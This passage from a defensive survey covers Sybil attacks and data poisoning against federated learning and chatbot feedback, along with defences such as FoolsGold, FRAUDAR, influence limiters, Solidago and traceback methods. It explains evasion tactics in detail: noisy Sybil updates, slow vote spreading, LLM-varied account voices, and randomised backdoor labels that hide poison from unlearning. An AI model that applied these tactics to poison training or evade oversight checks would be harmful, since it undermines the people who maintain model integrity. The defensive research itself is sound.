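The noise cancels out when the server adds the updates. For example, suppose both poisoned updates are (1, 0) and the noise is (0, 3). The Sybils send (1, 3) and (1, −3), which have a cosine similarity of −0.8. These updates appear strongly opposed, but they still add up to (2, 0).

This attack beat FoolsGold when the server compared all the model's parameters. Fung and colleagues countered it by comparing only the parameters that matter most to the model's answers, where adding noise risks spoiling the attack. When the server used fewer than 10% of the parameters, the attack's success fell to almost zero. But at about 1%, honest participants also began to look like colluders, and the model became less accurate.

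This filter probably performs better on MNIST than it would elsewhere. Most of each MNIST image is black background, so many of the model's parameters clearly don't matter. It is much harder to tell which parameters matter in a deep neural network. For their larger models, Fung and colleagues compared only the final layer and left the rest to later research.

The other attack was more successful. The Sybils track how similar their histories have become, sending poison while the similarity is below a threshold, *M*, and harmless noise while it is above. A lower threshold makes them harder to detect, but they also spend more time sending noise.

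In a test with two Sybils on MNIST, Fung and colleagues found that FoolsGold caught the attack if the threshold *M* was above 0.27. They then estimated how many Sybils an attacker would need, based on how often the Sybils could send poison. If Sybils can send poison only a quarter of the time, four of them have the influence of one that always sends it. At a threshold of 0.01, the attacker would need at least ten Sybils for every honest participant with data on the targeted subject. Without FoolsGold, slightly more than one per honest participant would be enough.

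FoolsGold therefore forced the attacker to use about ten times as many participants but didn't prevent the attack. That would be a substantial obstacle if each participant had to be a separate hospital, but a minor one if each were a free account, especially if only 20 honest people had data on the subject. The attacker also has to guess how many honest opponents there are and how strict the server's filter is. Fung and colleagues suggest making this harder by comparing a random selection of past updates each time.

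In a later paper, *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings* (2020), Fung and colleagues make narrower claims for the defence. They present it as an answer to Sybils that train on copies of the same poisoned data and stay in the system. It doesn't handle backdoors that an attacker splits across accounts. They also point out that Sybils could keep leaving and rejoining to stop the server linking their activity, since each return would start a new, empty history.

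Privacy protections can cause similar problems on their own. With secure aggregation, the server can recover only the sum of the updates, so it has no individual updates to compare. Differential privacy adds noise to protect private information, but the noise can also hide similarities between Sybils. *Mitigating Sybil Attacks on Differential Privacy based Federated Learning* (2020) notes that the defences of the time had difficulty detecting Sybils under these conditions.

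### When honest participants look more alike than Sybils

A recent experiment shows that FoolsGold can work well but can also fail completely. In *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026) divided real hospital records among ten simulated hospitals, which trained a shared model to predict which patients would die during their stay. From the tenth round, between two and fifteen Sybils also took part in training.

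The researchers measured the model with AUC, the chance that it gives a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Without an attack, FoolsGold's model scored 0.889. The table shows the results with ten Sybils, which made half the participants malicious. The median defence takes the middle value of each parameter across all updates, and Krum keeps only the update closest to its neighbours.

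| What the ten Sybils sent | FoolsGold | Median | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same random numbers | 0.888 | 0.500 | Below 0.5 |
| The same random numbers with a little noise | 0.893 | 0.500 | 0.893 |
| The same random numbers with a lot of noise | Failed | 0.792 | 0.897 |
| Updates from real records with reversed labels | 0.892 | 0.186 | 0.113 |

Label reversal is the most realistic of these attacks. Each Sybil trained normally on real patient records, but with deaths and survivals swapped. Tertulino and colleagues found that FoolsGold never gave these Sybils more than 4% of the total weight, while the other two defences let them reverse the model's predictions. In this case, the attackers' shared aim did make them look more alike than the honest hospitals.

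Enough noise reversed the result. If each Sybil adds independent noise of strength σ to a common set of random numbers, the expected similarity between two Sybils is 1/(1 + σ²). FoolsGold caught the Sybils when σ was 0.3, which gives an expected similarity of 0.92. When σ was 1, the expected similarity dropped to 0.5, and the Sybils were less alike than the honest hospitals. Five noisy Sybils were enough to lower the AUC of FoolsGold's model to 0.464.

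The rescaling step explains why the failure was so severe. Suppose honest hospitals have a similarity of 0.9 and noisy Sybils a similarity of 0.5, so their scores are 0.1 and 0.5. After the server divides by the highest score, the scores become 0.2 and 1. The final step gives the honest hospitals a weight of 0 and the Sybils a weight of 1. Something like this happened in the experiment, where the five Sybils' share of the weight rose from about a third to all of it in 16 rounds.

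This result is less alarming for two reasons. First, Tertulino and colleagues left out the filter for important parameters, which Fung and colleagues had added to deal with noise. Second, the noisy Sybils sent random numbers, which ruined the model without teaching it a specific error. A hospital would notice a model that had become worse than guessing. An attacker who wants to plant a specific error and stay hidden has to preserve a common direction underneath the noise, as in Fung and colleagues' attacks.

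No single amount of noise defeated all three defences. Krum failed against identical Sybils, while FoolsGold failed against noisy ones. An attacker who knows which defence the server uses can add the amount of noise that defeats it.

### When nobody sees the whole group

Comparing accounts only works if someone can see at least two of the attacker's accounts. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (Werthenbach and Pouwelse, 2023) studies training without a central server, where each participant exchanges models with a few neighbours and averages them. An attacker can connect each honest participant to just one Sybil, so that no honest participant has two to compare.

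SybilWall adapts FoolsGold by having participants pass on other participants' histories, so that a participant can discover that a neighbour closely resembles an account several steps away. Each history carries a digital signature so that nobody can change it on the way. Participants choose at random which history to pass on, with a probability proportional to λe^(−λ*d*), where *d* is the number of steps the history has already travelled. With λ at 0.8, each extra step makes a history less than half as likely to be chosen.

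Werthenbach and Pouwelse tested this with 99 honest participants on image datasets. SybilWall was consistently among the best defences they tried, though not always the best. Attacks with more Sybils were generally less successful, because participants had more chances to find a match. But backdoor attacks still slowly became more effective as training continued, and SybilWall couldn't stop a lone attacker. Combining SybilWall with a median reduced the backdoor's success but also lowered accuracy somewhat.

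The method also assumes that the attacker trains one poisoned model and gives copies to all the Sybils. Werthenbach and Pouwelse concede that a click farm, with many machines, could train a separate model for each account. A company that collects votes through several products has a similar problem if each product team sees only its own accounts. Sharing records between teams would help, but it would also let more people see users' data.

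### Accounts that keep doing the same things at the same time

Votes and labels don't come with ready-made updates to compare, so a company can instead compare what accounts did and when, as social networks do to catch fake likes and reviews. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014) built SynchroTrap for this purpose and used it at Facebook and Instagram. It groups accounts that repeatedly take the same actions at about the same time.

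The input is a list of actions, each with an account, a time and a target. The target might be the page someone liked or the network address they used. Two actions match if they have the same target and happen within a set period of each other. The similarity of two accounts is then

similarity = matching actions / all the different actions by either account

If two accounts each like five pages and four of the likes match, their similarity is 4/(5 + 5 − 4) = 0.67. The system links pairs whose similarity is high enough and treats each set of linked accounts as a group. Two accounts can be in the same group without resembling each other, as long as a chain of similar accounts connects them. This helps when an operator rotates accounts so that no two do exactly the same work.

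Requiring repeated matches over a long period reduces false alarms. Thousands of strangers may like a singer's page within an hour of a concert, but they are unlikely to keep liking the same pages at around the same times for the rest of the week. Cao and colleagues report that SynchroTrap uncovered more than two million malicious accounts and 1,156 large campaigns in one month.

Ordinary activity can lower the similarity between accounts, just as it can lower a disagreement rate. If each of the two accounts above also likes 20 unrelated pages, their similarity falls to 4/(25 + 25 − 4), or about 0.09. The trainer can reduce this effect by comparing only actions on one subject, but must first know which subject to examine.

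### Finding unusually dense groups

FRAUDAR, which Hooi and colleagues published in 2016, deals with this kind of disguise. It starts with a network that has accounts on one side and targets, such as products or pages, on the other. A link means that the account acted on the target. The method then looks for a set *S* of accounts and targets with an unusually large number of links between them, using the score

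*g*(*S*) = (total weight of the links inside *S*) / (number of accounts and targets in *S*)

A link to a target with *d* total links has a weight of 1/log(*d* + *c*), where *c* is a constant, so links to popular targets count for less. If *c* is 5, a link to a product with 10,000 reviews counts about a third as much as a link to one with 15.

Checking every possible group would take far too long. FRAUDAR instead starts with all accounts and targets and repeatedly removes the one whose removal reduces the total weight least, until none are left. It then returns the group that scored highest at any step. This group's score is at least half the highest possible score.

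Casting ordinary votes as a disguise doesn't help colluding accounts much. Suppose all links have equal weight and ten accounts vote on the same five obscure claims. This creates 50 links among 15 accounts and claims, for a score of 50/15 = 3.3. On the rest of the site, 1,000 honest users vote three times each on 500 claims, for a score of 3,000/1,500 = 2. If each of the ten accounts also casts 20 ordinary votes, their group still scores 3.3 because the score counts only links inside the group.

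Hooi and colleagues ran FRAUDAR on a network of 1.47 billion follower links from Twitter. It found a group of more than 4,000 accounts, most of which had posted tweets showing that they used services that sell followers. This is good evidence that searching for dense groups can find real fraud at a large scale, though it doesn't show how much fraud the method missed.

### What carries over to votes and labels

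Poisoned votes resemble fake reviews, but poisoning needs less activity. Someone who sells likes has to serve many customers, so the same accounts keep appearing together. An attacker who wants to teach a model one false claim can open 100 accounts and have each vote for it once. The 100 accounts and one claim are then joined by 100 links, which gives a score of about 1. This is lower than the honest users' score in the example above. The accounts also have no repeated actions for SynchroTrap to match.

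A trainer could still notice a sudden rise in votes on the claim, such as a hundred in one afternoon when it normally receives two a day. The attacker can avoid this spike by casting one vote a day for 100 days. The claim would then have about 300 votes instead of the expected 200, which is still seven standard deviations too many if votes arrive independently. But interest in real subjects rises and falls with the news, so the evidence would be much weaker than that calculation suggests.

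The trainer also has to decide what counts as the same target. A like belongs to a page with a fixed address, but attackers using a private chatbot may ask a hundred different questions and get different answers that all mention the same invented market crash. The trainer has to group the answers by meaning before looking for matching votes, and grouping mistakes could hide the attack or make ordinary votes look like one.

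A company decides what its paid raters label and often when they work, so two raters may share most of their targets and times because a manager gave them the same tasks. In that case, only their answers can provide evidence of collusion. Identical answers mean little if the question was easy, but two raters who repeatedly make the same unusual mistake are much more suspicious than two who are usually right.

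For votes, a trainer could apply the idea behind FoolsGold and calculate how training on each account's votes would change the model. Votes on differently worded answers might still push the model in the same direction. The calculation would take a lot of compute, and a single vote would give a noisy result, but the method would compare accounts by the effect the attacker needs their votes to have.

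### Shared account traces

Companies can also look for links unrelated to content, such as shared payment details or network addresses. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that it had used behaviour and metadata to identify networks of fraudulent accounts on its service. This is public evidence that at least one major AI laboratory looks for groups as well as individual offenders.

The people behind those accounts were collecting Claude's answers to copy its abilities into other models, not poisoning anything. That takes many requests, which gives investigators plenty of traffic to compare. A hundred accounts that each cast one vote would leave much less. The same kinds of traces could still help, particularly if one person had opened all the accounts in a hurry.

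Accounts can share a trace for innocent reasons, since everyone in an office or university may appear to use the same network address. A shared trace is stronger evidence of coordination when the accounts also have something unusual in common.

### AI-written variety

Similar wording used to be one of the easiest ways to find Sybil accounts, because inventing a different voice for each one was tedious. A language model can now easily give each account its own voice and interests, rewrite the same request a hundred ways, and keep up a harmless conversation between votes.

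*How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2025) warns that groups of AI-run accounts could coordinate covertly, join real communities and evade existing detectors. The paper is a forecast, mainly about propaganda on social media, so it doesn't establish how well such accounts would evade a particular test. But the ability to write varied text is already common, so a trainer should give little weight to two accounts sounding different.

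Software can vary the timing too, for example by having each account follow the working hours of a different city. But the attacker can't freely vary the votes' effect on the model. For a hundred votes to teach the model a false claim, most of them have to favour that claim or a similar one. Spreading the votes over related claims leaves fewer for each and may waste some of the effort, as Fung and colleagues' Sybils wasted rounds sending harmless noise.

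## New, bought and carefully built accounts

A contributor's record protects the trainer only if the contributor would lose something by abandoning it. Suppose a company suspends any account that casts five bad votes. If new accounts are free and their votes count in full from the first day, the suspensions would achieve very little, because an attacker can cast five bad votes, open another account and carry on.

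### Why a website can't count its users

In *The Sybil Attack*, which introduced the term, Douceur (2002) argued that a large system can't keep out Sybil accounts unless a trusted authority vouches that each account belongs to a different party.

Douceur imagines computers that know each other only through messages. Two of them can prove they are separate only by doing something that one couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the time one computer needs for one. The puzzles have to be easy enough for the weakest honest computer, so an attacker with 50 times that computer's resources can pass as 50 participants. Everyone also has to solve the puzzles at the same moment. If a website instead gives each newcomer a one-minute puzzle at sign-up, one computer can open 1,440 accounts a day.

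Letting existing members vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem. If a newcomer needs ten vouchers, an attacker who gets ten accounts in can use them to admit as many more as they like. Even an attacker with the resources for only one account can present a different name to each group of ten honest members, as long as the groups check at different times. With 1,000 honest members, the attacker can get 100 accounts this way.

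Douceur concludes that checks without an authority work only if all participants have nearly equal resources, everyone checks everyone at the same time, and more participants vouch for a newcomer than there are bad participants in the whole system. He considers these conditions unrealistic for any large system.

A chatbot company is better placed, because it runs the sign-up page and can ask for any proof it chooses. But it still needs a way to tell which accounts belong to the same person, and *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur doesn't provide one. Companies often rely on someone else's checks, such as a phone number or a work email address. Douceur warned that this is fragile, because the other organisation may change its system for unrelated reasons. His example was a storage network that identified computers by their internet addresses. A proposed privacy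 feature for those addresses would have removed much of the network's protection.

### The price of free names

If a company can't stop people from opening new accounts, it can make new accounts less useful. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (1999; journal version 2001), Friedman and Resnick showed that making new accounts less useful is more or less unavoidable.

In their model, random pairs of players meet in each round, and each player chooses to cooperate or betray the other. They get 1 point each if both cooperate and nothing if both betray. If only one betrays, the betrayer gets 2 points and the other player loses 1. A fraction α of the players leave after each round and new ones replace them. Everyone can see what each name has done before.

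If players can't change their names, they can punish anyone who betrayed a partner in the previous round, and nearly everyone cooperates. If names are free, a player can betray someone, take a new name and come back as an innocent newcomer. This is whitewashing. To deter it, established players have to treat newcomers badly some of the time, which Friedman and Resnick call making newcomers "pay their dues". The average payoff per round is then about

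1 − α / (2 − α)

If 10% of the players leave each round, this is 1 − 0.1/1.9 ≈ 0.95, so the community loses about 5% of what it could have had because names are free.

Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where people sometimes make mistakes, no stable arrangement does much better than always punishing newcomers. The advantage of an established name over a new one has to exceed the gain from a betrayal. Punishing newcomers only after somebody has misbehaved would help little, because with thousands of players somebody nearly always has.

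A trainer can impose the equivalent of dues by giving a new account's votes less weight, or none, until it has built up a record. This also reduces the influence of honest newcomers. Friedman and Resnick cite an online support group for parents of premature babies that began verifying its members after a girl who said she was 15 had deceived them for months. The atmosphere of suspicion discouraged some newcomers.

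### Getting round the record

Whitewashing costs the attacker the price of a new account and any dues the company imposes. A new account has no bad votes to find, but the company can still see that it is new. If new accounts usually cast 5% of the votes on a subject and suddenly cast 60%, that is suspicious, although a big news story could also attract newcomers. The attacker also has to return to the same target, and may reuse a device or payment card. Tracking name changes isn't enough. eBay made a seller's feedback follow any change of name, but Friedman and Resnick noted that the seller could register again with a new email address.

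A more patient attacker behaves well until the company trusts the account. Yu (2008), in *SybilGuard*, warns that the later damage can far exceed the earlier contribution. In a network where people store each other's backups, for instance, the harm from destroying someone's data is much greater than the benefit of having stored it.

Building this kind of reputation takes an attacker time and honest work, though a language model can now do much of that work. The remaining signal is the change in behaviour, which a long record can hide. Suppose an account casts 400 honest votes, 24 of which conflict with the model's predictions, and then casts ten poisoned votes that all conflict. Its disagreement rate rises from 6% to 8.3%, less than two standard deviations above the average for honest users. But if the company looks at the last ten votes separately, it sees ten conflicts in a row.

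A company can also make trust quicker to lose than to gain. Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, argues that this works only if creating an identity takes money or effort. Otherwise, an attacker who loses an account's reputation can start again with a new one.

The attacker can skip the waiting by buying or stealing an old account. Testing the account's old record won't help, because an honest person cast those votes. The best signal is the handover, when the device, location, working hours and interests may all change at once. The company can then treat the account as new for a few weeks. This would inconvenience an honest user who had just moved abroad and bought a laptop, but much less than a ban would.

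If an attacker pays real users for their votes, no account has to change hands. Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008), mention a side market around Digg, a site where users voted on news stories, in which people paid to get articles rated highly. As with other collusion between real users, the main remaining signal is their shared target.

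Because these tricks leave different traces, a company can look at several signals at once, but averaging them can hide a bad score. A recently bought account might score 0.9 for age, 0.9 for past accuracy and 0.1 for continuity of use. The average is 0.63, which looks fine. Prost proposes using the lowest score instead, so that a high score on one signal can't make up for a low score on another. In simulations with synthetic data, this lowered the ranks of networks of fake identities and groups of colluders once they cheated by more than a little. It also made honest accounts' ranks reflect their quality less accurately.

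### What an attack costs

A simple formula gives the number of accounts an attacker needs:

accounts needed = poisoned inputs needed ÷ inputs allowed per account before detection

In Hillel and colleagues' fake-news experiment, 100 poisoned votes were enough to change which headline the model usually picked. An attacker needs 20 accounts to cast that many votes if the company catches each account after five, but only two if it catches each account after 50.

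An attacker's total cost is the number of accounts multiplied by the cost of each, including building its record. The table starts with 20 accounts at a hypothetical price of $1 each and shows how different measures change the total.

| Measure | Accounts | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | $20 | 1 day |
| One vote per account per day | 20 | $20 | 5 days |
| Company holds votes for 14 days and catches 80% of the accounts | 100 | $100 | 15 days |
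| $10 fee per account | 20 | $220 | 1 day |
| All three | 100 | $1,100 | 19 days |

Under the rate limit, an attacker can finish in five days with 20 accounts or in one day with 100. If accounts are free, using 100 adds no extra cost, which is why Prost says that rate limits also depend on identities having a cost. A limit still gives the company more time to notice the attack.

The delay helps because the company can discard everything a caught account has sent before the model learns from it, so only accounts that go undetected for the 14 days can influence the model. If one in five does, the attacker has to open 100 accounts to keep 20. A product that retrains every few hours, as Cursor's coding agent can, loses most of this benefit unless the company holds back the newest feedback.

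Requiring an honest voting record makes each account more expensive for an attacker. If an account must first cast 50 honest votes, and each vote costs the attacker two cents, the requirement adds $1 per account, or $100 for 100 accounts. The requirement therefore gives little protection when a record is cheap to build.

The formula also assumes that the company catches accounts one at a time. If catching one leads the company to the other 19 through their shared traces, the attacker may lose the whole investment before reaching 100 votes.

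Honest people also have to pay the fees that look effective in the table. With a million users, a $10 fee would collect $10 million but make this attack cost only $1,100, which would hardly deter someone who expected to profit from a false report of a market crash.

Friedman and Resnick's analysis of fees shows the same problem. They imagine rich players who mind losing money only a hundredth as much as poor players do. In their game, betraying someone earns 1 point more than cooperating, so the fee for a new name has to reach about 100 to deter a rich player. But if a tenth of the players leave each round, a poor player can expect to earn only about 10 points in total from cooperating, so a fee high enough to stop rich cheats would keep every poor player out.

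Gupta, Saia and Young (2019), in *Resource-Competitive Sybil Defenses*, try to make honest users pay much less than the attacker. Their currency is computer time, which participants spend on solving puzzles. The total cost to honest participants per unit of time is at most of order

*J* + √(*T*(*J* + 1))

where *J* is the rate at which honest people join and *T* is the attacker's spending. If *J* is 1 and *T* is 10,000, this comes to about 142, ignoring constants. With no attack, honest participants pay only in proportion to the number of people joining. The researchers also prove that no method of this general type, in which participants pay to join and pay again after enough of the membership has changed, can do much better.

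The guarantee keeps Sybils below half of all accounts if the attacker controls no more than an eighteenth of the computing power. That limit is much too weak for votes on an obscure subject. Yu, Shi and colleagues point out in *DSybil* that perhaps 1% or 0.1% of a site's honest users vote on any one item. An attacker with 100,000 accounts could therefore outvote the honest users of a site with 10 million to 100 million people.

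### Limiting influence instead of finding the culprit

A company doesn't have to decide whether an account is malicious if it can limit the harm the account could do. Resnick and Sami's 2007 influence limiter does this for websites that recommend things such as articles and films. A rater starts with almost no influence and earns more by being right.

Before an account rates an article, the system predicts whether a particular reader will like it. The rating changes the prediction. When the reader later gives an opinion, the system checks whether the change made the prediction better or worse, and credits or debits the rater accordingly. The most damage a rater can do on the next item is then

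*c*/*n* + the total improvement from the rater's earlier ratings

with any earlier damage subtracted. Here *n* is the number of Sybil accounts the system has to withstand and *c* is the total damage it will accept from them.

For example, if *c* is 1 and *n* is 100, a new account can do 0.01 of damage. Suppose the system predicts a 50% chance that the reader will like an article, and the account's rating would normally raise that to 90%. If we measure error as the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, a wrong prediction of 90% has an error of 0.81, compared with 0.25 for a prediction of 50%. The potential damage is the difference, 0.56, so the limiter lets the prediction rise only to about 51%. If the reader does like the article, the error falls by about 0.01, and the account's allowance nearly doubles. After seven correct ratings like this, the account can use its full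 influence.

An account that behaves well and then attacks can therefore do no more harm than the good it has done plus its small starting allowance. Padding its record with ordinary votes doesn't help much, because a rating that agrees with what the system already predicts changes nothing and earns no credit. In Min and colleagues' simulations, such padding was enough to defeat a test of voting records.

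The guarantee covers only the immediate effect of each rating. An attacker may be able to enter ratings that look harmless now but mislead later predictions, and Resnick and Sami consider this a serious threat because recommendation algorithms are often public. The method also treats all errors as equally important, so an account could gain influence through film reviews and use it on medical advice.

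To use the limiter when training a chatbot, a company would need a trusted source for the later opinion, such as paid raters. The raters would have to check votes on enough of the subjects an attacker might choose. If nobody checks the votes about the stock market, for example, the system can't identify which of those voters deserve influence.

Limiting newcomers' influence also discards some honest information. Resnick and Sami proved in 2007 that the limiter discards at most on the order of log(*n*/*c*) of information from each honest rater. In the example above, if *n* rose from 100 to 10,000, an account would need about seven more correct ratings to reach full influence.

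In 2008, they proved that any equally robust system must discard about that much in the worst case, because some accounts will look skilled by luck. If 1,000 accounts guess at random, about one will be right ten times in a row. With a million, about one will be right 20 times in a row. The system has to wait until an account's record is longer than luck could explain, even if the account belongs to an honest expert. If the number of Sybils is unlimited, the system has to ignore everyone.

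This is an obstacle for public feedback. Most records on Chatbot Arena are short, so many honest voters would leave before their votes counted for much.

DSybil reduces the loss by relying on how honest people tend to vote. On sites like Digg, a few very active users vote for a large share of the good stories, so a reader needs to find only a few reliable guides. DSybil learns whom each reader should trust from that reader's own experience. It gives accounts more trust for supporting a good story only when the accounts the reader already trusts haven't supported it enough, so a Sybil gains no trust by voting for a story that already has enough trusted support.

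Yu and colleagues tested this using a year of data from Digg. Even with 10 billion Sybil votes on each story and an average of 1,239 honest ones, only about 12% of the recommendations were bad. The figure fell to 6% if the reader had used DSybil for a day before the attack, and 4% after a month. This is consistent with Resnick and Sami's result, because the number of bad recommendations still grows with the logarithm of the number of Sybils voting on an item. DSybil therefore needs a loose limit on that number. Yu and colleagues suggest requiring each account to solve a puzzle every week that takes a computer one minute. One computer could then run about 10,000 accounts, and a million hijacked computers could run 10 billion.

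DSybil protects only one reader, who learns whether each recommended story was good. A company training a single model for everyone would have to choose whose experience to learn from. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* addresses part of this problem with a protocol that protects every group of honest users at once, including groups with incompatible tastes. The protocol limits the damage each malicious user can do, so an attacker with more accounts could still do more.

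### How Solidago assigns votes

Volunteers on the website Tournesol compare YouTube videos and say which they would recommend more widely. The site combines identity checks with limits on influence. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024) describes the system that turns these comparisons into scores.

Solidago first gives each user a trust score between 0 and 1. Users start at 1 if they have an email address from an organisation that Tournesol expects to control its accounts carefully. An address at the World Health Organization would qualify, but one from Proton Mail wouldn't, because anyone can create many of those. Everyone else starts at 0 and can gain trust when other users vouch for them. The system repeats this calculation until the scores settle:

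trust = min(1, starting trust + 0.8 × the sum of vouches received)

A vouch is worth the voucher's trust divided by the sum of 5 and the number of people they vouch for. A fully trusted user who vouches for one person gives them 0.8 × 1/6 = 0.13. If the user vouches for five people, each gets 0.08. Because of the added 5, vouching for a second person takes little away from the first.

Someone who vouches for 1,000 fake accounts gives each about 0.0008 in trust, or slightly less than 0.8 in total. The fakes can vouch for each other, but Hoang and colleagues prove that one user's vouches can never add more than four times that user's own trust to the system. Douceur's model had no such limit because a new account had as much power to vouch as an old one.

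The second step turns trust into voting rights. Ignoring everyone with little trust would be safe, but Tournesol's users wanted newcomers to count. Solidago therefore gives them a minimum voting right on each video, and limits the extra weight this creates to

2 + 0.1 × the total trust of the users who rated the video

Suppose 30 fully trusted users have publicly rated a video. The limit is 2 + 0.1 × 30 = 5. If ten users with no trust also rate it, each gets half a vote, and if 1,000 do, each gets 0.005 of a vote. Either way, together they have 5 of the 35 votes.

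An attacker can therefore gain little by adding more accounts, but can still crowd out honest newcomers. If ten honest users with no trust share those 5 votes with 990 Sybils, the honest users' combined weight falls from 5 votes to 0.05.

Videos that no trusted user has rated are more vulnerable, because Sybils can hold both available votes. As a final safeguard, the step that combines users' scores lets one full vote move a video's score by at most 0.1. Two votes can still make a difference to an obscure video, since they can raise its score from 0 to 0.2, or about 20 points on the displayed scale of −100 to 100.

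(Users can also rate videos privately, which protects someone who criticises an employer or a government. Solidago gives private ratings half the weight, because outsiders can't audit them.)

In simulations, the scores became more accurate as the share of trustworthy users rose. When most users were trustworthy, looser limits on influence gave better results. The system has run on Tournesol since September 2023, and by the time of the paper over 10,000 active users had made more than 190,000 comparisons. The deployment shows that a public site can use trust scores without excluding newcomers, but Hoang and colleagues don't report a test against real attackers.

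### Checking for people, and for different people

Solidago relies on employers and universities to know who is a separate person, but most websites rely on weaker checks. Yu and colleagues wrote that verifying users by text message fails if the attacker can get cheap phone accounts, and that asking for a passport or credit card raises privacy concerns and scares users away. In *The Sybil Attacks and Defenses*, Mohaisen and Kim (2013) dismissed checks on network addresses because an attacker with a large network of hijacked computers has addresses in many places.

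A CAPTCHA asks a visitor to do something that is easy for people and hard for software, such as reading distorted letters. Attackers can copy the puzzle to their own website and have its visitors solve it. Mohaisen and Kim also noted that image-processing software could beat some versions. AI agents that can view and click on web pages make it harder to find tasks that people do better than software. Even a perfect CAPTCHA would show only that a person was present, and the same person could solve another one later.

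Companies still use such checks. Chatbot Arena, for example, was adding logins and reCAPTCHA in 2025. These checks can stop crude scripts and raise the price of an account. But the networks of fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported in February 2026 got past whatever checks the company had at sign-up, so a trainer shouldn't assume that each account with a login belongs to a different person.

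Proof of personhood aims to show that each account belongs to a different human being, preferably without revealing who it is. Friedman and Resnick proposed an early version, which they called a once-in-a-lifetime identifier. They explain it with an envelope and a sheet of carbon paper:

1. A user writes a new pseudonym on a sheet of paper and seals it in an envelope with the carbon paper.
2. The user signs the outside with their real name and sends it to an organisation that issues identifiers.
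3. The organisation checks that this person hasn't had an identifier before, then signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper copies its signature onto the sheet inside.
4. The user opens the returned envelope and shows websites the signed pseudonym.

The organisation knows that the user has a pseudonym but not which one. In practice, encryption takes the place of the envelope. The organisation could still guess the user's pseudonym by watching which new one appears soon after a request, so users who want privacy should wait a random time before using theirs.

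This would make records much more useful, because someone who lost a good reputation couldn't start again under another certified name. A company could therefore trust newcomers without making them earn that trust first. Users would have to decide how widely one identifier should apply. If it covered every AI company, an attacker banned by one would find it harder to move to the next, but the companies could also link an honest person's activity across all their products.

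The scheme still needs somebody to establish who each person is. Prost mentions "pseudonym parties", where people meet in person to get their identifiers. Since nobody can attend two parties at once, holding them simultaneously would provide the kind of test that Douceur thought impractical for computers. But getting a chatbot's users to attend one would be difficult.

People can also lend or sell their identifiers. Friedman and Resnick expected most people to be very reluctant to do this if the identifier was tied to their real identity. The market for votes on Digg suggests that some would at least sell a vote, which takes less trust than handing over an identity. Proof of personhood would not stop people from selling votes, or stop a hundred real people from agreeing to vote the same way.

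## Tracing a misbehaving model back to the users responsible

Some poisoned input will get past all these checks, and a company may discover it only when the finished model misbehaves. The company can then work backwards from the bad output to the training data that caused it, a process researchers call traceback.

Traceback is easier in one respect than judging inputs in advance, because the company now knows what the attacker wanted. A vote for a false headline may look ordinary among a million others until the model starts repeating the headline. If the company can identify who cast that vote and confirm that it was poison, it can add a proven case to the user's record, which is much stronger evidence about the user's later inputs than a high disagreement rate.

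### Poison Forensics

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, described what they believed was the first traceback system for neural networks. It needs the model, all its training data, and one input that the model misclassified, along with the wrong label. It then narrows down the suspects:

1. For each training example, estimate how the model's parameters would change if the model forgot that example.
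2. Divide the examples into two clusters, so that those with similar effects end up together.
3. Make a copy of the model forget one cluster. To do this, train the copy to consider every label equally likely for examples in that cluster, while keeping the usual labels for everything else.
4. If the copy is at least as confident in the wrong answer as the original was, treat the cluster as innocent and drop it. Then divide the remaining examples again.
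5. Stop when no more clusters can be dropped. The remaining examples are the suspected poison.

Step 3 is a form of approximate unlearning, which imitates retraining the model without certain data but takes much less computation. In one test, the attacker had added a yellow square to some training images and given them a false label. The model's confidence in that label, calculated from its losses, was about 91%. Unlearning an unpoisoned cluster raised it to 98%, while unlearning the poisoned cluster lowered it to 0.1%.

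Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, precision was at least 98.4% and recall at least 96.8%. Attackers who tried to make their poison resemble honest data mostly weakened their own attacks. In a face recognition test, this disguise cut the attack's success rate from 99.5% to 28%, and the system's precision was still 96%.

The output is a list of examples, so the company must have recorded who supplied each one. It also needs to see all the data, which is impossible if contributors keep theirs private.

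### Why removing one user's data can mislead

A simple way to trace bad output to users rather than to training examples is to remove each user's data in turn and see whether the output disappears. An earlier system, Camel, does this with approximate unlearning. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama et al., 2024) shows that colluding users can defeat it.

Suppose ten users supply training data, and two of them, A and B, each add 100 copies of the same false claim. The model learns the claim if its training data contains at least 60 copies.

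| Data removed | Copies left | Does the model repeat the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | Yes |
| A's | 100 | Yes |
| B's | 100 | Yes |
| An honest user's | 200 | Yes |
| A's and B's | 0 | No |

Removing one user's data at a time makes A and B look as innocent as everyone else, because the poison from either of them is enough to make the model misbehave. The company could instead remove each pair of users in turn. Ten users form only 45 pairs, but 1,000 users form 499,500, and the test would still fail if there were a third such poisoner.

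Rose and colleagues prove a more general version of this. If a fraction α of the training data is honest, training tries to minimise

α *L*(honest data) + (1 − α) *L*(poisoned data)

where *L* is the model's average error on each kind of data. If one model can make both errors as small as possible, it minimises the total for any α between 0 and 1. Removing one of several copies of the poison changes α but not which model is best. This is plausible for a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model misbehave when it sees a trigger. Honest data rarely contains the trigger, so a large model can learn the rule without getting worse at anything else. Real training doesn't find a perfect minimum, so removing one copy may have some effect in practice.

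Oddly, approximate unlearning can do better here than retraining from scratch, because it actively teaches the model to be unsure. In Rose and colleagues' simplified analysis of a backdoor, the probability of the wrong answer after unlearning is

*p* + *f*(1/*C* − *p*)

where *p* is the probability before unlearning, *f* is the fraction of the poison unlearned and *C* is the number of possible labels. With ten labels and *p* at 99%, unlearning A's half of the poison lowers the probability to about 55%, which is easy to notice.

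An attacker can make that drop much smaller by putting random labels on some of the poisoned examples. The model might then give the wrong label a probability of only 15%, which is still the highest if the other nine labels get about 9% each. Unlearning half the poison would lower the 15% to 12.5%, and the company could easily mistake that for ordinary variation.

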